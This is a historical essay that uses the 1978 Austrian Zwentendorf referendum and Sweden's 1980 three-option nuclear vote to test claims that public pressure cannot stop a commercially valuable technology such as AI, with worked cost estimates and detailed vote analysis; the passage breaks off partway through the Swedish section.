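# Antinuclear referendums as precedents for stopping a commercially valuable technology such as AI

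## The claim about AI, and what nuclear power and referendums involve

Antinuclear referendums are popular votes on whether a country should build, start or keep running nuclear power stations. Austrians voted in 1978 to leave a finished reactor switched off, Swedes voted in 1980 on how to give up theirs, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011. Germany never held a national vote, but after decades of protest its parliament ordered the reactors shut, and the last one stopped in April 2023.

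Antinuclear referendums now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people argue that no public pressure could stop AI development because companies and governments stand to earn so much from it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because trillions of dollars a year can be made from it. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower gains in capability, though not for a halt to training. People who doubt that AI is unstoppable cite nuclear power, which some countries rejected even though it also promised a great deal of money. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power from the research group AI Impacts, concludes that political decisions can determine whether a society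 uses a technology.

How much the nuclear cases prove depends on which claim is being tested. The general claim, that public pressure cannot stop any technology of great commercial value, is false if even one public gave up reactors that were worth a lot of money. The restricted claim is that no society can forgo a technology that has no close substitute and gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the restricted claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They accept that a society may delay or regulate such a technology, but deny that it can do without it altogether. They set nuclear power aside on the ground that coal, oil, gas and dams do about the same job for nearly the same price.

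No vote on a reactor can directly refute the restricted claim, since a country without reactors still has electricity. But the nuclear record can show how much the decision to give up reactors depended on having a substitute. It matters whether publics gave them up only where a cheap replacement was available or also where it was expensive, and whether they kept to the decision when the replacement's price rose.

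### What a finished reactor is worth

Nuclear power stations are expensive to build but cheap to run. Most of a plant's lifetime costs, often as much as 70 percent, fall before it starts up, according to *Nuclear economics*, a page from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Capital accounts for at least 60 percent of the levelised cost of a new plant's electricity, according to *Economics of Nuclear Power* from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own association. Levelised cost is the cost of building and running a plant over its whole life divided by all the electricity it delivers, which is the price at which the plant breaks even.

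A good part of that capital cost is interest. A reactor usually takes more than five years to build, against about two for a gas-fired plant, and it earns nothing during that time while the debt grows. The cost of its electricity therefore depends heavily on the rate of return that investors want. In a 2020 comparison that the World Nuclear Association cites, electricity from a new Russian reactor cost 27 dollars per megawatt-hour at a rate of 3 percent and 57 dollars at 10 percent. Across the countries compared, new reactors were the cheapest option at 3 percent, but at 10 percent their median cost was above that of both coal and gas.

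Most of this stops mattering once a reactor starts up. AI Impacts quotes estimates by the investment bank Lazard that electricity in the United States costs 129 to 198 dollars per megawatt-hour from a new reactor and 29 dollars from an existing one. *Nuclear is most affordable dispatchable source of low carbon electricity* (2020), a report by the nuclear news agency NucNet, gives a cost of under 40 dollars for older reactors with extended operation, compared with up to about 80 dollars for gas and up to almost 100 for coal.

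The difference in cost between a new reactor and an old one is mostly sunk cost, money already spent that no later decision can recover. An owner who has to abandon a project before work begins loses only the profit the plant would have made beyond its entire cost, which may be little or nothing. Stopping halfway through construction loses the owner more, because less remains to be paid while the income still to come is the same. The loss is greatest on the day the plant is ready to start, so in a referendum held then, the public would be deciding whether to give up the reactor when it is worth most. After that, the loss shrinks as the plant's remaining years of service run down.

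A worked example gives an idea of the sums. Take a reactor of 700 megawatts, close to the size of the Austrian one, that runs 80 percent of the year:

700 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 4.9 million megawatt-hours, or 4.9 terawatt-hours

Assume that each megawatt-hour sells for 20 euros more than it costs to produce, counting only the costs that the owner would save by not running the plant:

4.9 million megawatt-hours × 20 euros ≈ 98 million euros a year

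That is what the owner forgoes each year if the plant stays shut. The 80 percent is reasonable, though perhaps slightly low for a modern plant. Reactors worldwide averaged 83.7 percent in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). The 20 euros is a guess, but it can be compared with prices in a settlement that the German government reached with four power companies in 2021. Germany's environment ministry, the Bundesumweltministerium, lists a payment to the company RWE of 33.22 euros for every megawatt-hour that one of its plants could no longer produce. The settlement also includes a lower price, 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour, for production rights that one company could sell to another. According to a 2021 analysis on the German site umweltFAIRaendern, the official explanation was that this was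 the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. At the lower price, the owner of the reactor in the example forgoes about 68 million euros a year, and at the higher price about 163 million.

This sum excludes the cost of construction. Suppose the reactor would have run for forty years. At an interest rate of 7 percent, forty yearly payments of 98 million euros are worth about 1.3 billion on the day of start-up. If the plant cost 3 billion to build, it was a bad investment. A vote that keeps it shut still destroys 1.3 billion euros of value, just as it would if the plant had cost only 1 billion. So a critic who calls reactors uneconomic and a critic who says that voters threw away something valuable can both be right about the same plant. Economists call such a plant a stranded asset, because it can no longer earn back what it cost if it is not allowed to run.

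The owner's loss also differs from the country's. A country that shuts a reactor bears the difference in cost between running it and getting the electricity another way, plus the harm from any smoke and carbon dioxide the replacement emits. It avoids the risk of an accident and the trouble of dealing with more waste. If a cheap, clean substitute is available, the country's loss may be small even when the owner's is large.

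### The oil shock and three accidents

Governments had reasons to want reactors besides the owner's profit. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their exports, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Many countries burned oil in their power stations and had almost none of their own. Reactors could make them less vulnerable to fuel prices, because fuel is a small part of a reactor's running cost. The World Nuclear Association estimates that doubling the price of uranium adds only about 10 percent to the cost of electricity from the best American plants, whereas in a gas-fired plant fuel can make up 90 percent of the cost of producing one more unit of electricity. Uranium is also compact enough to ship and store easily.

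France went furthest. Its government announced a huge building programme without a parliamentary debate, under the slogan that France had no oil but did have ideas, and the country came to draw about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Elsewhere the oil crisis strengthened existing plans. Austria had planned its first nuclear power station in the 1950s and was building it before the crisis. The company behind it later told television viewers that nuclear power would protect them from "extortion by oil providers", as quoted in the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Voters who rejected reactors were therefore rejecting a promise of national independence as well as low running costs.

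Three accidents had the opposite effect. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted, though little radioactivity escaped. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test and burned for days, spreading fallout over much of Europe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

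Most of the decisions came within two years of a major nuclear accident. Sweden voted a year after Three Mile Island. Italy voted nineteen months after Chernobyl and again three months after Fukushima, and Germany's government settled on its final closing date within about three months of Fukushima. Austria, the exception, voted in November 1978, before any of the three accidents.

### What a vote can decide

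Referendums can be binding or advisory. After a binding referendum, such as Austria's, the state must carry out the result. An advisory referendum, such as Sweden's, leaves the final decision to parliament, which may interpret the result or set it aside. This gives politicians more freedom to choose a policy, especially when the ballot offers more than two options and none wins a majority.

Italy's constitution provides for the abrogative referendum, which can only repeal an existing law or part of one. Voters can use it to strike out legal provisions that help the government build or run a reactor, but not to order the government to close one. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, the 2011 vote was on whether to cancel some 70 legislative and regulatory measures that the government had taken over three years to make new reactors possible. The result is valid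 only if a majority of eligible voters take part, so people who want to keep a law can do better by staying home than by voting to keep it. If 45 percent of the electorate votes for repeal and everyone else stays home, the law survives, but if another 6 percent votes to keep it, turnout passes the threshold and repeal wins.

A vote, or a government's decision without one, can lead to a ban, a phase-out or a moratorium. A ban forbids the activity outright. Austria's parliament passed one in December 1978, a month after the referendum; *After the referendum*, on the Zwentendorf power station's website, gives its German name as the *Atomsperrgesetz*. A phase-out closes existing reactors by a set date or after they have produced a set amount of electricity. Germany used both methods at different times. In May 2011 Chancellor Angela Merkel set the end of 2022 as the final date, according to AFP's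 *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear exit* (2021). A moratorium temporarily stops new reactors but leaves existing ones running.

Politicians use these words loosely. In March 2011 the German government used "moratorium" for a three-month shutdown of the country's oldest reactors, which went further than a stop on building. The shutdown outlasted its term, and the essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites it as a temporary measure that became part of a permanent phase-out. The essay suggests that an AI pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable models, might also become permanent. Stops can weaken too, because a later parliament can repeal an ordinary law that bans reactors, and new legislation can fill the gap that an abrogative vote leaves in the statute book.

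For this reason, we can learn little from a referendum's result about whether the public stopped a technology. Five questions are more informative, and they apply equally to Germany, which held no referendum.

1. What did the country give up? A finished reactor, a running one and a plan on paper are worth very different amounts, for the reasons in the worked example.
2. Who decided? Voters, parliaments, courts and power companies all had a hand in these closures. A company may drop a project that was losing money anyway and let protesters take the credit, so the answer calls for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the vote or the protest.
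3. What actually stopped? It may have been one plant, all new building, or every reactor in the country.
4. How long did it stay stopped?
5. What replaced it? Sometimes the replacement was another fuel. Sometimes it was displacement, in which the activity carries on elsewhere and the country imports the product. Italy has had no working reactor since 1990, and about 5 percent of the electricity it uses still comes from nuclear power, all of it from abroad.

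## Austria 1978: a finished reactor that never ran

Zwentendorf is a village on the Danube, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. When Austrians voted on its nuclear power station on 5 November 1978, the plant was complete, and so at its most valuable, and its first load of fuel was on site. They voted against opening it by a margin of less than one percentage point, and it never ran.

### A plant that few people questioned

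Austrian politicians and scientists wanted nuclear power more than the electricity companies did. According to Bayer's history of the dispute, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* (*Momentum Quarterly*), the companies hesitated because they could still build cheap hydroelectric plants and because Austria had no uranium of its own. But the two big parties, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), expected reactors to bring low electricity prices, growth and jobs.

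The decision to build came in 1968, when the ÖVP was governing alone. In 1970 the national electricity company, the Verbundgesellschaft, set up a joint firm with the electricity companies of seven of the nine states and took half the shares. A year later, new cost estimates led it to ask for a two-year delay, according to Martinovsky (2012), *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*, a University of Vienna thesis. It wanted to build a hydroelectric plant on the Danube first, because it expected that plant to produce cheaper electricity with a lower risk of breakdowns. Industry and the government of Lower Austria, the state around Zwentendorf, protested, and the owners voted in March 1971 to go ahead. So before work began, the largest owner had doubted that the reactor was a good investment.

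Politics also influenced the choice of site. In 1962 the federal geological survey advised against Zwentendorf, according to Alexander Tollmann, a geology professor who later led one of the main campaigns against the plant. Lower Austria's governor, Andreas Maurer of the ÖVP, wanted the project for his state and got it. Between April 1972 and January 1978 the health ministry issued 53 partial permits with more than 1,000 conditions.

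### How local protests became a national campaign

In the early 1970s, more than half of the people living near the Zwentendorf site favoured the plant, and over 30 percent were indifferent. About 200 people joined a protest drive to the site in 1970. At a licensing hearing in 1972, an opponent, Walther Soyka, brought powers of attorney from about 900 people, and police removed him when he would not stop talking.

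Two other projects drew far more opposition. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, about 20,000 people demonstrated against a reactor that Switzerland planned at Rüthi, just across the border, and the main regional newspaper supported them. In Upper Austria, opponents of a second Austrian plant, planned at St. Pantaleon near Linz, collected around 75,000 signatures in 1974. When the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky of the SPÖ, came to Linz in April 1975 to discuss nuclear power, most of the audience of about 3,500 opposed him. The St. Pantaleon project was soon delayed by two years and later lapsed.

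Most of these early protesters were conservatives, or conservationists who considered themselves unpolitical. Left-wing groups joined in greater numbers in 1975, after some 28,000 people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany. The local groups then formed a national federation, the Initiative Österreichischer Atomkraftwerksgegner (IÖAG). It demanded that Zwentendorf stay shut, that Austria build no other reactors and store no nuclear waste, and that neighbouring countries build no reactors near the Austrian border.

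Austrian radio carried only occasional items on the country's nuclear plans before 1976, but coverage then grew steadily until the 1978 vote, according to the Österreichische Mediathek, the national sound and video archive.

The government helped the movement grow. From October 1976 it held public discussions in cities around the country, where experts for and against nuclear power were supposed to inform undecided people. Few undecided people came. Organised opponents filled the halls, asked why no politicians were on the stage, and passed resolutions. In Linz they occupied the platform and the event broke up. In Vienna the audience voted out the chairman. In a survey in May 1975, before the discussions, 55 percent of respondents considered nuclear power stations more dangerous than other kinds; afterwards 64 percent did. Martinovsky takes these figures from Tollmann, who attributed the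 change to the government's campaign. Protests were also spreading abroad in those two years, so the discussions may not have caused the whole increase.

In June 1977 about 8,000 people gathered at Zwentendorf. In October some 6,000 assembled outside the chancellery in Vienna, where Kreisky refused to speak to them and called them "a few rascals". In January 1978 the plant's owners had to bring in the fuel by helicopter, because activists had discovered the plan for a secret delivery.

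### Why Kreisky called a vote

By 1978 the authorities thought the plant met all the legal requirements, and the SPÖ had enough seats to act alone. But Kreisky did not want his party to take sole responsibility for a project that both big parties had started, especially with an election due in 1979, so he asked for the ÖVP's consent.

Many ÖVP politicians, especially those close to industry, still wanted the plant. But in the summer of 1978 their leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks with Kreisky and united the party behind a "yes, but" position, which accepted nuclear power in principle but put safety first and considered the safety questions unresolved. Bayer sees an electoral motive, since Swedish opposition parties had come to power in 1976 after making nuclear power a campaign issue and the ÖVP hoped to do the same. The House of Austrian History dates the party's change of course to 1977,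 and another of its pages, *1974–1978*, describes the ÖVP as becoming an anti-nuclear party "overnight". That exaggerates the change, because the ÖVP advised its supporters to follow their consciences, and Taus was the only one of its leaders who clearly came out for a No.

Kreisky's solution was a referendum, which activists, the SPÖ's youth organisation and the federation of industry had already suggested. Heinz Fischer, the SPÖ's parliamentary leader, later recalled that Kreisky explained the idea to colleagues while recovering from an operation. Kreisky thought it wrong to waste billions of schillings, but just as wrong to force the plant through and let the ÖVP escape responsibility. He said a majority would certainly vote Yes and the ÖVP would have to accept the result. Polls showed that about 60 percent of eligible voters wanted the plant to start.

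Fischer pointed out that Austrians could vote only on a law that parliament had passed, and that the plant did not need a law. The SPÖ therefore wrote one. Its first section required parliament's permission to start any nuclear power station, and its second gave Zwentendorf that permission. All three parties in parliament agreed to hold the referendum, though the two opposition parties disliked the law.

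The referendum was binding, but only on whether this particular law took effect. If the law failed, the legal position would stay as it was, and nothing in it would forbid the owners to start the reactor. Heinrich Neisser and Fritz Windhager, who wrote about the referendum, pointed this out before the vote.

### "We can't waste all that money!"

The money already spent was the strongest argument for the plant, in the opinion of Heinz Stockinger, an opponent who wrote *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* for the Salzburg antinuclear group PLAGE. The plant's directors told a parliamentary committee in June 1978 that about 8.5 billion schillings, including the fuel, would be tied up in it by the end of the year. If it did not start, keeping it ready would cost another 32 to 55 million schillings a month, they said.

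By then the 8.5 billion was a sunk cost, apart from whatever the owners could get for the fuel and equipment. A no vote could waste only the plant's future earnings.

Supporters also warned that without Zwentendorf the lights would go out, or the government would have to triple or quadruple the price of electricity to hold down demand. The plant's television advertisement promised protection from oil producers and said that Austria had uranium, although a lack of uranium was one reason the electricity companies had hesitated. The SPÖ, the trade unions and the electricity industry all campaigned for a Yes, and the industry sent out a 24-page brochure.

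The opponents had much less money. Tollmann counted about 2,000 donors, most of whom gave between five and a few hundred schillings. Their main poster listed eighteen objections, including that the site lay in an earthquake zone, that no country had found a permanent store for nuclear waste, and that nobody could evacuate Vienna. On the poster they also argued that nuclear electricity was the most expensive kind, and that Austria could use hydropower instead or convert the plant to an ordinary fuel. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz and many actors and writers backed the opponents. Kreisky's son Peter belonged to a group of Social Democrats against the plant.

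On 23 October, less than two weeks before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if the No side won. "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," he told reporters, adding that a No would not leave him unaffected. He was worried about turnout because polls suggested that his party had failed to mobilise its supporters, so he linked the plant to his own popularity to get them to vote.

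### The result

The No side won by 30,068 votes, 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.47 percent to 49.53. Voters would have approved the plant if 15,035 of those who voted No had voted Yes. Turnout was 64.1 percent.

These figures come from the interior ministry's return, which Bayer reprints. The House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978* gives 1,606,308 as the number of people who took part. It also puts the Yes share at 49.33 percent, which does not add up to 100 with the No share of 50.47 percent. The ministry's No total is better because the No votes in the nine states add up to it exactly.

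| State, roughly from west to east | No (%) | Turnout (%) | No votes minus Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 84.4 | 75.8 | +87,317 |
| Tyrol | 65.8 | 44.5 | +49,446 |
| Salzburg | 56.8 | 61.0 | +22,371 |
| Upper Austria | 52.7 | 68.0 | +29,291 |
| Carinthia | 45.9 | 63.0 | −17,771 |
| Styria | 47.2 | 58.0 | −25,279 |
| Lower Austria | 49.1 | 71.8 | −11,508 |
| Vienna | 44.6 | 63.7 | −79,429 |
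| Burgenland | 40.2 | 68.0 | −24,370 |

Vorarlberg decided the result. It had only about 3 percent of the electorate, but its No lead was almost three times the national margin, and the rest of Austria voted Yes by about 57,000 votes. Vorarlbergers had been arguing about nuclear power since the Rüthi protests, longer than most Austrians. Elsewhere, industrial areas tended to vote Yes and farming areas No, and opposition was stronger near nuclear sites in Austria or abroad. But in Zwentendorf, 55.6 percent of voters voted Yes, perhaps because of the money the plant brought the village.

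### How far the vote was about Kreisky

Many Austrians, including opponents of the plant, came to believe that Kreisky had lost the vote by hinting that he might resign. In their view, ÖVP supporters who had nothing against nuclear power voted No to get rid of him.

Party loyalty mattered. In a survey by Dieter Bichlbauer and Hannes Wimmer, published in 1979, 52 percent of SPÖ supporters said they had voted Yes and 13 percent No. Among ÖVP supporters, the figures were 9 percent Yes and 53 percent No. But Bichlbauer and Wimmer thought the result would have been about the same without the parties' influence. Some ÖVP supporters had voted No against their own views on nuclear power, while many SPÖ supporters who opposed the plant had stayed at home to avoid voting against Kreisky. The study has weaknesses. Karl Blecha, the SPÖ's central secretary, chaired the society that presented it, and only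 24 percent of respondents said they had not voted, when the true figure was about 36 percent.

A survey in the summer of 1980 supports the point about people who stayed at home. Stockinger uses it in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* to argue that the damage Kreisky did to his own side is a legend. The Institut für Grundlagenforschung, a polling institute in Salzburg, asked 1,500 people how they would vote if the referendum were held again, and 52.5 percent were against the plant. A narrow majority of those who were sure they would vote favoured it, but 64 percent of those who might not or would not vote were against it. The institute thought most of these reluctant opponents were SPÖ supporters who did not want to defy their party. Kreisky may therefore have kept more No voters at home than he provoked into voting. But the survey came after the Three Mile Island accident and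 nearly two years after the referendum, so it is weak evidence of what people thought in November 1978.

Kreisky claimed in his memoirs that without his intervention the defeat would have been catastrophic. Bayer gives more weight to the ÖVP's failure to call for a Yes. Many people in districts where the party dominated did not vote, and he thinks the party could have mobilised enough nuclear supporters among them for Yes to win.

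With a margin this small, Kreisky's hint, the ÖVP's silence or the campaign in Vorarlberg could each have decided the result. The surveys are too crude to show whether Kreisky helped or harmed his side, but they do not support the view that the referendum was merely a vote on him. In Vorarlberg the SPÖ had won 35.6 percent of the vote in the 1975 election, but only 15.6 percent voted for the plant. A large share of its supporters there must have voted against their chancellor's wishes or stayed at home.

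### The ban and the attempts to reverse it

On the night of the vote, Kreisky told Fischer that a narrow No was better for the party than a narrow Yes, which would have plagued it until the election. He offered to resign, but the SPÖ leadership refused and gave him wider powers. The leaders then worried that the plant's owners might go to court for an operating licence, which the referendum had not ruled out. To prevent this, they drafted the ban, which parliament passed unanimously on 15 December 1978. The ban went further than the referendum required, and it became the immediate legal obstacle to starting the reactor.

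The ban also removed the subject from the election campaign. In May 1979 the SPÖ won the best result in its history. In *The Austrian nuclear power referendum*, a paper for the polling company GfK, Gehmacher and Plasser (1980) used survey data to examine how the nuclear issue affected Austrians' attitudes and votes in that election. They thought the issue mattered so much because the election came so soon after the referendum. It did not stop Kreisky from winning a few months after his defeat, so at least some Austrians must have rejected his reactor without wanting to lose him as chancellor.

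For more than six years the owners kept the plant ready to start. They had considered converting it to fossil fuel, but each option had a problem. Austria had promised the International Energy Agency not to build more oil-fired stations, conversion to coal would have cost as much as a new plant, and nobody could guarantee enough gas. In November 1980 about 421,000 people, 8 percent of the electorate, signed a petition to lift the ban, while a rival petition to strengthen it got 147,000 signatures. A parliamentary subcommittee met thirteen times to discuss the first petition but reached no conclusion.

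The last attempt to lift the ban came closer. Polls in the early 1980s had moved clearly in favour of nuclear power, and Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, wanted a second referendum. Parliament could have repealed the ban by a simple majority, but the big parties had committed to asking the voters again, and Sinowatz wanted two-thirds of parliament to call the vote. On 21 March 1985 his motion won 91 votes to 90, far short of two-thirds. The ÖVP voted against it as a bloc, though many of its members supported nuclear power. Bayer thinks the party's leaders probably did not want to give the SPÖ a victory. That spring the owners agreed to wind up the project quietly and began to sell the fuel and parts of the plant.

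Zwentendorf's total cost was about 14 billion schillings (1.02 billion euros), including maintenance and winding-up. That is roughly 5.5 billion schillings more than was tied up in the plant at the end of 1978. At the monthly rates the directors had predicted, keeping the plant ready until March 1985 would have cost between 2.4 and 4.2 billion. A large part of the total was therefore spent on keeping the plant ready in the hope that the vote would be reversed.

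In 1981 the owners asked for 7.2 billion schillings in compensation, arguing that the ban was an expropriation. Austrian courts rejected the claim, the constitutional court twice refused to strike down the ban, and an appeal to Strasbourg also failed. Since the companies were largely in public hands, most of the loss fell on the public anyway.

### Chernobyl and the later consensus

The Chernobyl accident ended the argument over Zwentendorf. Within days, in May 1986, Sinowatz, both presidential candidates and the mayor of Vienna declared the project over. Anton Benya, the trade union leader who had been among its strongest supporters, said he would now rely on hydropower alone. According to a 1998 text by PLAGE, 85 to 90 percent of Austrians had opposed nuclear energy since then.

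Bayer argues that this consensus came from political leaders, although Austrians often trace it to the protesters of the 1970s. He read the parliamentary debates from 1978 to 1986 and found that the movement had almost no influence after the referendum. The parties set policy together with the unions and business associations that shared in Austrian policymaking. In 1985 some Social Democrats even cited reactors in neighbouring countries, which the movement had campaigned against, as proof that the technology was safe. In Bayer's view, politicians made opposition to nuclear power part of the national identity only after Chernobyl.

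The polls and the vote of 1985 support him, though a study of parliamentary debates is bound to find politicians at the centre of events. The public had not turned firmly against nuclear power in 1978, and an agreement between two parties might have brought the reactor back. Even so, the referendum had a lasting effect, because anyone who wanted to start the reactor first had to win another vote. Without the referendum, the plant would probably have been running for years by the time of Chernobyl, and Sinowatz would have had to close a working power station.

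The ban, still in force in 2026, was an ordinary law until 1999, when parliament wrote it into the constitution. Repealing it now takes a two-thirds majority. Campaigners have since concentrated on reactors abroad. In January 2002 about 915,000 people, 15.5 percent of the electorate, signed a petition that threatened a veto over Temelín, a Czech nuclear plant near the border. A petition in March 2024 against presenting nuclear power as green attracted far fewer, from 1.1 percent of voters in Tyrol to 2.0 percent in Lower Austria, according to the Bundesministerium für Inneres' *Volksbegehren "Nein zu Atomkraft-Greenwashing"*. Austrians may be no more favourable to nuclear power than before, as people have less reason to sign when there is no reactor at home to stop.

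Coal replaced some of the electricity that Zwentendorf would have produced. In the 1980s a coal-fired power station opened a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr, where it could use power lines meant for the reactor. It burned coal until 2019. Austria paid for this second power station and its fuel while the finished reactor stood idle. Hydropower supplies more than half of the country's electricity, but in 1984 protesters also stopped a planned dam on the Danube by occupying wetlands near Hainburg, east of Vienna.

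Austria also imports electricity, some of it from Czechia, which has reactors, so some of the electricity used in Austria still comes from reactors abroad. Austrian suppliers cover their sales with certificates from hydropower and other renewable sources. On paper, their customers therefore use no nuclear electricity, but the certificates do not change what flows across the border.

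## Sweden from 1980: a promise to close by 2010 that was not kept

Sweden voted on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, sixteen months after Austria, and had more to lose. Six reactors were already running and supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Four more were finished, and two were under construction. All three options on the ballot called for eventually closing every reactor, and parliament then set 2010 as the final year. But Sweden started up the other six reactors first, and as of December 2026 six of the twelve are still running.

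### How nuclear power divided the parties

Until the early 1970s, the parties in parliament agreed on building reactors. Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history published by the state-owned power company, dates the break to 1973. That year Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics who had once worked in the Swedish nuclear industry, urged the Centre Party's conference to reconsider nuclear power. The party made opposition to it a defining issue, and in the 1976 election promised to start no more reactors and to close the existing ones by 1985. The party did very well, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, formed the first centre-right government in 44 years.

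Fälldin could not get his coalition partners to carry out the promise. In 1977 parliament passed a compromise of sorts, the Conditions Act, which allowed owners to fuel a new reactor only after they had shown a "completely safe" way of dealing with the waste. The coalition collapsed over nuclear power in October 1978, and the Liberals governed alone until the next election. *Efter folkomröstningen*, a 1980 editorial in the conservative journal Svensk Tidskrift, complained that the issue had paralysed Swedish politics for nearly seven years.

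The Social Democrats, in opposition under Olof Palme, supported nuclear power. They and most of parliament opposed a referendum. The Left Party Communists, or Vpk, complained in a 1978/79 motion that parliament had rejected their proposal for one every time they made it. On 4 April 1979, a week after the accident at Three Mile Island, Palme announced that he now favoured a referendum, and the other parties agreed within hours.

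Löfstedt, writing in 1992 and quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026), thought Palme feared losing more antinuclear voters to the Centre Party in the election that September. Palme (1980), in *Energi för en säker och trygg framtid*, a pamphlet for the referendum campaign, denied that his party had panicked. He wrote that its 1975 and 1978 congresses had promised to reconsider nuclear power if anything changed their view of the risks. He said the party had to accept the demand for a referendum because a careful study of the accident would not be ready until after the election.

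Both accounts are probably true. The party could have studied the accident without holding a referendum, but a vote after the election let antinuclear Social Democrats support their party in September and oppose reactors later. Like Kreisky in Austria, Palme turned to a referendum with an election approaching, but the Social Democrats still narrowly lost and Fälldin returned to power.

### Three options, and none for keeping nuclear power

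Swedes called the options "lines". The table is based on the official ballot texts and final count in *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), a report by Statistiska centralbyrån, the national statistics office.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Moderates (conservatives) | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Left Party Communists, Christian Democrats |
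| Six running reactors | Phase out as the need for electricity allows | Same as Line 1 | Close within ten years |
| Six finished or unfinished reactors | Use, then phase out | Same as Line 1 | Never start |
| Reactors beyond these twelve | None | None | None |
| Ownership of nuclear plants | Not mentioned | State and municipalities | Not mentioned |
| Votes | 904,968 | 1,869,344 | 1,846,911 |
| Share of valid ballots | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

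Another 157,103 people, or 3.3 percent, handed in blank ballots, which counted as valid. Turnout was 75.6 percent.

The fronts of the Line 1 and Line 2 ballots carried the same text, which proposed a phase-out at a pace that took account of the electricity needed for "employment and prosperity" but gave no date. Reactors would close in an order based on safety. The back of the Line 2 ballot added proposals for energy saving, research on renewable sources, a safety study of every reactor, a ban on direct electric heating in new permanent housing, and a tax on excess profits from hydropower. Line 3 included a ban on uranium mining and an end to reactor exports, and its supporters wanted an immediate shutdown if safety studies showed that one was needed.

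People who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option to vote for, because a year after Three Mile Island no large party would put one on the ballot. The Moderates were the obvious party to offer it, and Folkkampanjen's *The Referendum*, an account by the antinuclear campaign, says that they did not want to close any reactors. Palme suspected the same. He accused Line 1 of sailing "under false flag" because some of its leading supporters openly wanted to keep building reactors.

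Palme gave four reasons for an eventual phase-out. He thought politicians had to respect people's fear of an accident even if only a minority felt it. He expected uranium to run out, and he thought relying on it for the long term might lead to breeder reactors, which need less uranium but produce plutonium that could be used in weapons. He also thought renewable sources could make a real contribution within a decade or two.

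Palme opposed closing the reactors quickly because of the cost. Leaving them unused, he argued, would be a "gigantic" destruction of capital, equal to five years of investment by Swedish industry. As in Austria, this was partly a sunk-cost argument. His better argument was that Sweden would have to pay for a replacement. Imported oil met about 70 percent of the country's energy needs, and he saw no substitute ready except coal-fired power stations. Even so, more than 1.8 million people voted to close the reactors within ten years.

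### A vote for twelve reactors or for none

Line 2 beat Line 3 by only 22,433 votes, and neither came close to a majority. People could interpret the result differently depending on how they added up the votes.

Added together, Lines 1 and 2 won 58 percent of the vote for doubling the number of reactors. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo of 4 April, read the result this way and reported that two finished reactors could now start. According to Folkkampanjen, the Swedish government had decided before the vote that if Lines 1 and 2 jointly beat Line 3, it would consider that the industry's method of storing waste satisfied the Conditions Act. The campaigners found it absurd to settle a technical question by a vote on something else.

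But the same ballots could be read as a mandate for closure. Line 2 and Line 3 together had 78 percent, and supporters of both had campaigned for a real phase-out. A Christian Science Monitor editorial, *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power*, pointed out that the most open-ended option had done worst. Since every option included a phase-out, we cannot tell from the ballots alone how many people wanted one. Opinion research is better evidence. Around the time of the vote, 66 percent of Swedes wanted to give up nuclear power in the long run, according to *Rätt till ersättning vid avveckling av kärnkraft på grund av politiska beslut* (2026), the interim report of Kärnkraftsersättningsutredningen, a government inquiry into compensation for closed reactors.

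The two readings are compatible, because majorities both accepted twelve reactors for the time being and wanted none eventually. The winning option did not specify when the reactors would close.

Jobs seem to have mattered to many voters. Towns that depended on paper, steel or aluminium voted heavily for nuclear power, and people living close to reactors were among its keenest supporters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Swedes -- sticking with the cheaper way to keep warm -- vote nuclear*. The official county results were more mixed. Line 3 had its worst result, 24.9 percent, in Malmöhus county, where the Barsebäck plant stood. But it beat its national share in Halland (42.8 percent), the county of the Ringhals plant, and in Uppsala county (41.4 percent), which has the Forsmark plant. If living near a reactor made people favour nuclear power, the effect did not reach far beyond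 the nearest towns.

### Whether the third option split the vote

Folkkampanjen calls the referendum a demonstration of political manipulation. In its account, the choices were originally a slow stop and a quick stop. As the referendum approached and opinion clearly favoured the quick stop, the Social Democrats added a second slow stop to split the vote.

The charge that Line 2 was meant to defeat Line 3 makes sense only if Line 2 attracted people who would otherwise have voted for Line 3. If it didn't, a second slow option would have divided the slow vote and made it easier for Line 3, the quick option, to come first, which it nearly did. Line 2 may have attracted such voters, since its supporters described it as a phase-out "with common sense" and it included much that environmentalists wanted.

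In the official count, Lines 1 and 2 together had 927,401 more votes than Line 3. If the same people had voted in a contest between one slow and one quick option, about 464,000 of them, half that difference, would have had to switch to Line 3 for it to win. That is one in four Line 2 voters. Loyal Social Democrats might have split that way if they had to choose between the Moderates' line and the Centre Party's, but Folkkampanjen offers no survey to show that they would have.

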